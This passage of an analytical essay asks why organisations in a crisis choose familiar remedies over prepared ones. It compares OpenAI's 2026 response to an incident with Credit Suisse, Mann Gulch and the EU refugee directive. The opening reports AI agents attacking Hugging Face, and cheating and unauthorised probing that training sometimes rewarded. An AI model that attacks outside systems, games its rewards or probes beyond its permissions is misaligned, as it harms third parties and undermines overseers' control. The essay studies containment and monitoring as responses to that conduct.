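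But containment addresses only part of the problem, because properly aligned agents would not have attacked Hugging Face even with an open route to it. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded them. In an interview that Zvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In September the company shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had fallen short in alignment tests. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, raises the concern that OpenAI keeps confusing measures that treat the symptoms of misalignment with measures that reduce it. On that view, OpenAI needed an alignment method but mostly adopted better ways to detect misalignment.

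OpenAI might also have made many of the changes anyway. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 7 August it had decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and its policy already committed it to pausing at that threshold. But the incident explains some of the changes, since the first restrictions on research came immediately after the break-in and before that decision. Nobody outside the company can say how much the incident contributed to the other changes.

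The most important alternative explanation is that OpenAI had no other method ready to use. Researchers were still testing debate in the laboratory, and formal verification could not handle a large language model's behaviour, so OpenAI would have had to finish developing either one before using it.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose companies are equally likely to be rigid or open-minded. Rigid companies always choose familiar methods, while open-minded ones choose a reserve method half the time when a usable one exists. If there was only a 20% chance that a usable one existed in July, an open-minded company would still have chosen familiar methods 90% of the time. OpenAI's choice of familiar methods should then raise our estimate that companies are rigid only from 50% to about 53%. If a usable reserve method had certainly existed, the estimate would have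 risen to 67%. So we can learn a lot from OpenAI's response about which methods were ready, but very little about how a company would treat a reserve method that was ready. Other fields have had remedies that were ready, or at least worked, when an emergency arrived.

### Credit Suisse

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed that large banks should be able to fail without a public rescue. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, prepared a plan for Credit Suisse that would cancel one class of the bank's bonds and turn another into shares, together providing about 73 billion francs of new capital. The bank could stay open, and its investors would bear the losses instead of taxpayers.

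In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so quickly that Credit Suisse was about to fail. FINMA had the plan ready, but on Sunday 19 March the government instead announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with a federal guarantee against some losses and very large emergency loans. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the original plan had been a feasible alternative.

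The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. No country had tried it on a bank of that size, and investors might have wondered which bank would be next. It was also unclear how American securities law applied to the bonds. A takeover by a stronger rival, by contrast, was a remedy that bankers and ministers understood.

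Keller-Sutter may have been right, but there is no way to test what would have happened otherwise that weekend. The takeover did prevent a wider panic, although it left Switzerland with a single bank whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual output. The plan may also have been useful even unused, because it gave the government a fallback if UBS refused. But a decade of preparation on paper had not persuaded the people in charge to rely on it. They used only one part, cancelling about 16 billion francs of bonds, which a Swiss court ruled unlawful in October 2025.

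### Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, began spreading towards a crew of firefighters, most of whom had parachuted in that afternoon. They ran uphill through dry grass as the fire gained on them. With perhaps a minute left, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped and lit another fire in the grass ahead. The grass burned off quickly, and Dodge lay down in the ashes, where there was nothing left for the main fire to burn. He called to the others to join him, but they ran on. Thirteen of the 16 men died. Dodge survived almost unhurt, and two others reached safety over the ridge.

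Dodge apparently thought of the method on the spot, though people on the American plains had long used something similar in grass fires. The crew had never practised it, and lighting a fire in front of men running from one looks insane to anyone who doesn't know the reason. The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) that the crew had also stopped functioning as a group by then. Dodge had missed much of that season's training and hardly knew some of the men, so they had little reason to trust him when they could not understand his order.

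Drawing a general lesson from one fire is risky, especially when most of what we know comes from three survivors. Some of the men may not have heard Dodge over the noise. Still, the fire is an unusually clear example of a remedy that worked but that the men didn't use because none of them had seen it before. The US Forest Service later taught firefighters about escape fires, which take little time to explain in advance.

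### The Temporary Protection Directive

The European Union adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia had displaced large numbers of people. It lets member states immediately give a whole group of refugees the right to live and work in the EU, without examining each person's asylum claim. For more than 20 years they never used it. Italy and Malta wanted to activate it in 2011, during the uprisings in North Africa, but other countries did not agree. Member states did not use it in 2015 either, when more than a million people reached Europe, many of them from Syria. In 2020 the European Commission proposed repealing it.

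Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activating the directive on 2 March, and the member states agreed unanimously two days later. By the end of the year nearly 4 million people had protection under it.

| Case | State of the unused remedy | Time to decide | Familiar alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | Detailed plan, untried on so large a bank | Days | Takeover by a rival | Takeover |
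| Mann Gulch | Improvised, unknown to the crew | About a minute | Running | Running |
| Temporary protection | Law in force, similar to schemes from the 1990s | Eight days | Millions of separate asylum claims | Unused law |
| OpenAI in 2026 | Alignment methods still in laboratory tests | Weeks | More isolation and monitoring | More isolation and monitoring |

The directive was much easier to adopt than the other remedies. Officials already knew how to issue residence permits and assign school places, and several countries had run similar schemes for Bosnians and Kosovars in the 1990s. The directive needed no trial, unlike the Ebola vaccine. Mistakes were also survivable. For example, some people registered in two countries, and the Commission launched a system for sharing registrations about three months after activation. If a method for controlling a powerful AI had a flaw, there might not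 be three months to fix it.

Ease of use can't explain why governments chose it in 2022, though, because it had been just as easy to use in 2015. The alternative and the politics had changed. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa for 90 days, so border states could not realistically keep them out, and processing millions of individual claims would have overwhelmed the asylum system. This time, the unused remedy was less burdensome than the familiar one. Governments that had resisted refugees in 2015 also felt far more sympathy for Ukrainians. The legal scholar Meltem Ineli-Ciger called the contrast "a tale of double standards" in the subtitle of a 2022 essay on the activation. Preparation allowed governments to respond quickly once these circumstances made them want to.

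OpenAI's pause resembles the directive more than any of its technical measures do. The pause was costly and the company had never done one, but a written policy already committed it to pausing, everyone understood the commitment, and carrying it out required no new science. The same is true of a ban on live internet access or a 14-day wait. Debate and formal verification are closer to the Swiss plan or the vaccine, since they have to work well the first time anyone relies on them.

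### Threat and rigidity

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton gave a general account of such choices in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that when an organisation is threatened, its members take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, while control moves towards the top. Both changes make the organisation fall back on its best-practised responses. Those responses exist for good reason and often work well against a familiar threat, but they can be disastrous against a new kind.

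Some of the clearest evidence in the earlier research their paper reviewed concerned individuals. In a well-known puzzle, a person must measure out 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After several puzzles that are solved the same way, the person gets one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. The psychologist Emory Cowen found in 1952 that people under stress were more likely to keep using the long method.

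Evidence about whole organisations is more mixed. Henrich Greve's *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998) found that American radio stations became more likely to change their format when their audience fell below the level they aimed for. This looks like the opposite of rigidity. The findings may be compatible if disappointing results make managers experiment, while a threat to the organisation's survival makes them cling to what they know. It is hard to say in advance which of these an AI incident would be.

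Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of newspapers facing the internet, distinguishes rigidity in spending from rigidity in routines. Newspapers that saw the internet as a serious threat became much more willing to spend money on it, but they also held more tightly to their routines, and so built websites that closely copied the printed paper.

This fits OpenAI quite well. The company accepted monitoring that used a fifth as much computing as the work it covered, and it stopped its most valuable training runs. It then spent most of the money and time on things it already knew how to do. It also centralised its response to incidents, as threat rigidity would predict, although it had reason enough to do so after warnings failed to reach its leaders in May and June. But it stayed open to outside information, bringing in METR, Redwood Research and the security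 company CrowdStrike to examine the incident and giving outside evaluators deeper access a few months later. Gilbert found that newspapers were more likely to break with their print routines when outsiders helped shape the new venture, so the Goodfire arrangement could matter more than its size suggests.

### Knowing what to ask for

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a related explanation for why some disasters change policy and others don't. He argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that change tends to come when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A disaster can supply the problem and sometimes the mood, but specialists have usually spent years on the proposal beforehand. The opportunity often passes before anyone could develop a proposal from scratch.

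The US Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares such events and finds that earthquakes in the United States led to more focused policy debates than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety and knew what they wanted.

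Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar argument about AI. She argues that a warning shot can change people's minds only if they already believe that this kind of event would show AI to be dangerous, can recognise it quickly when it happens, and see an obvious next step. Otherwise they will find a way to treat it as a curiosity or an ordinary security failure.

Events after the break-in mostly fit this pattern. Members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that same month, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article on Representative Lieu's website. A kill switch is an old idea that anyone can understand without knowing how models learn. OpenAI promised the White House independent testing, which people had also been proposing for years.

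A crisis is more likely to change policy when a proposal is ready, but governments can also improvise. The Swiss government wrote emergency law over a weekend to make UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse possible, and left a finished plan unused. A prepared proposal also has to look less frightening than whatever people can improvise.

Supporters of reserve methods therefore need a request that a worried executive could accept within days. In August 2026 someone who worked on monitoring could ask OpenAI to switch on its existing monitors for every evaluation with tools. A supporter of debate would have had to ask it to rebuild a frontier training run around a method whose players learn to fool the judge, and which nobody had tested on agents that use computers for days at a time. It might have been realistic to ask OpenAI to train a smaller model with debate, since it was already carrying out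 smaller training runs to gather evidence about alignment while its largest run was on hold.
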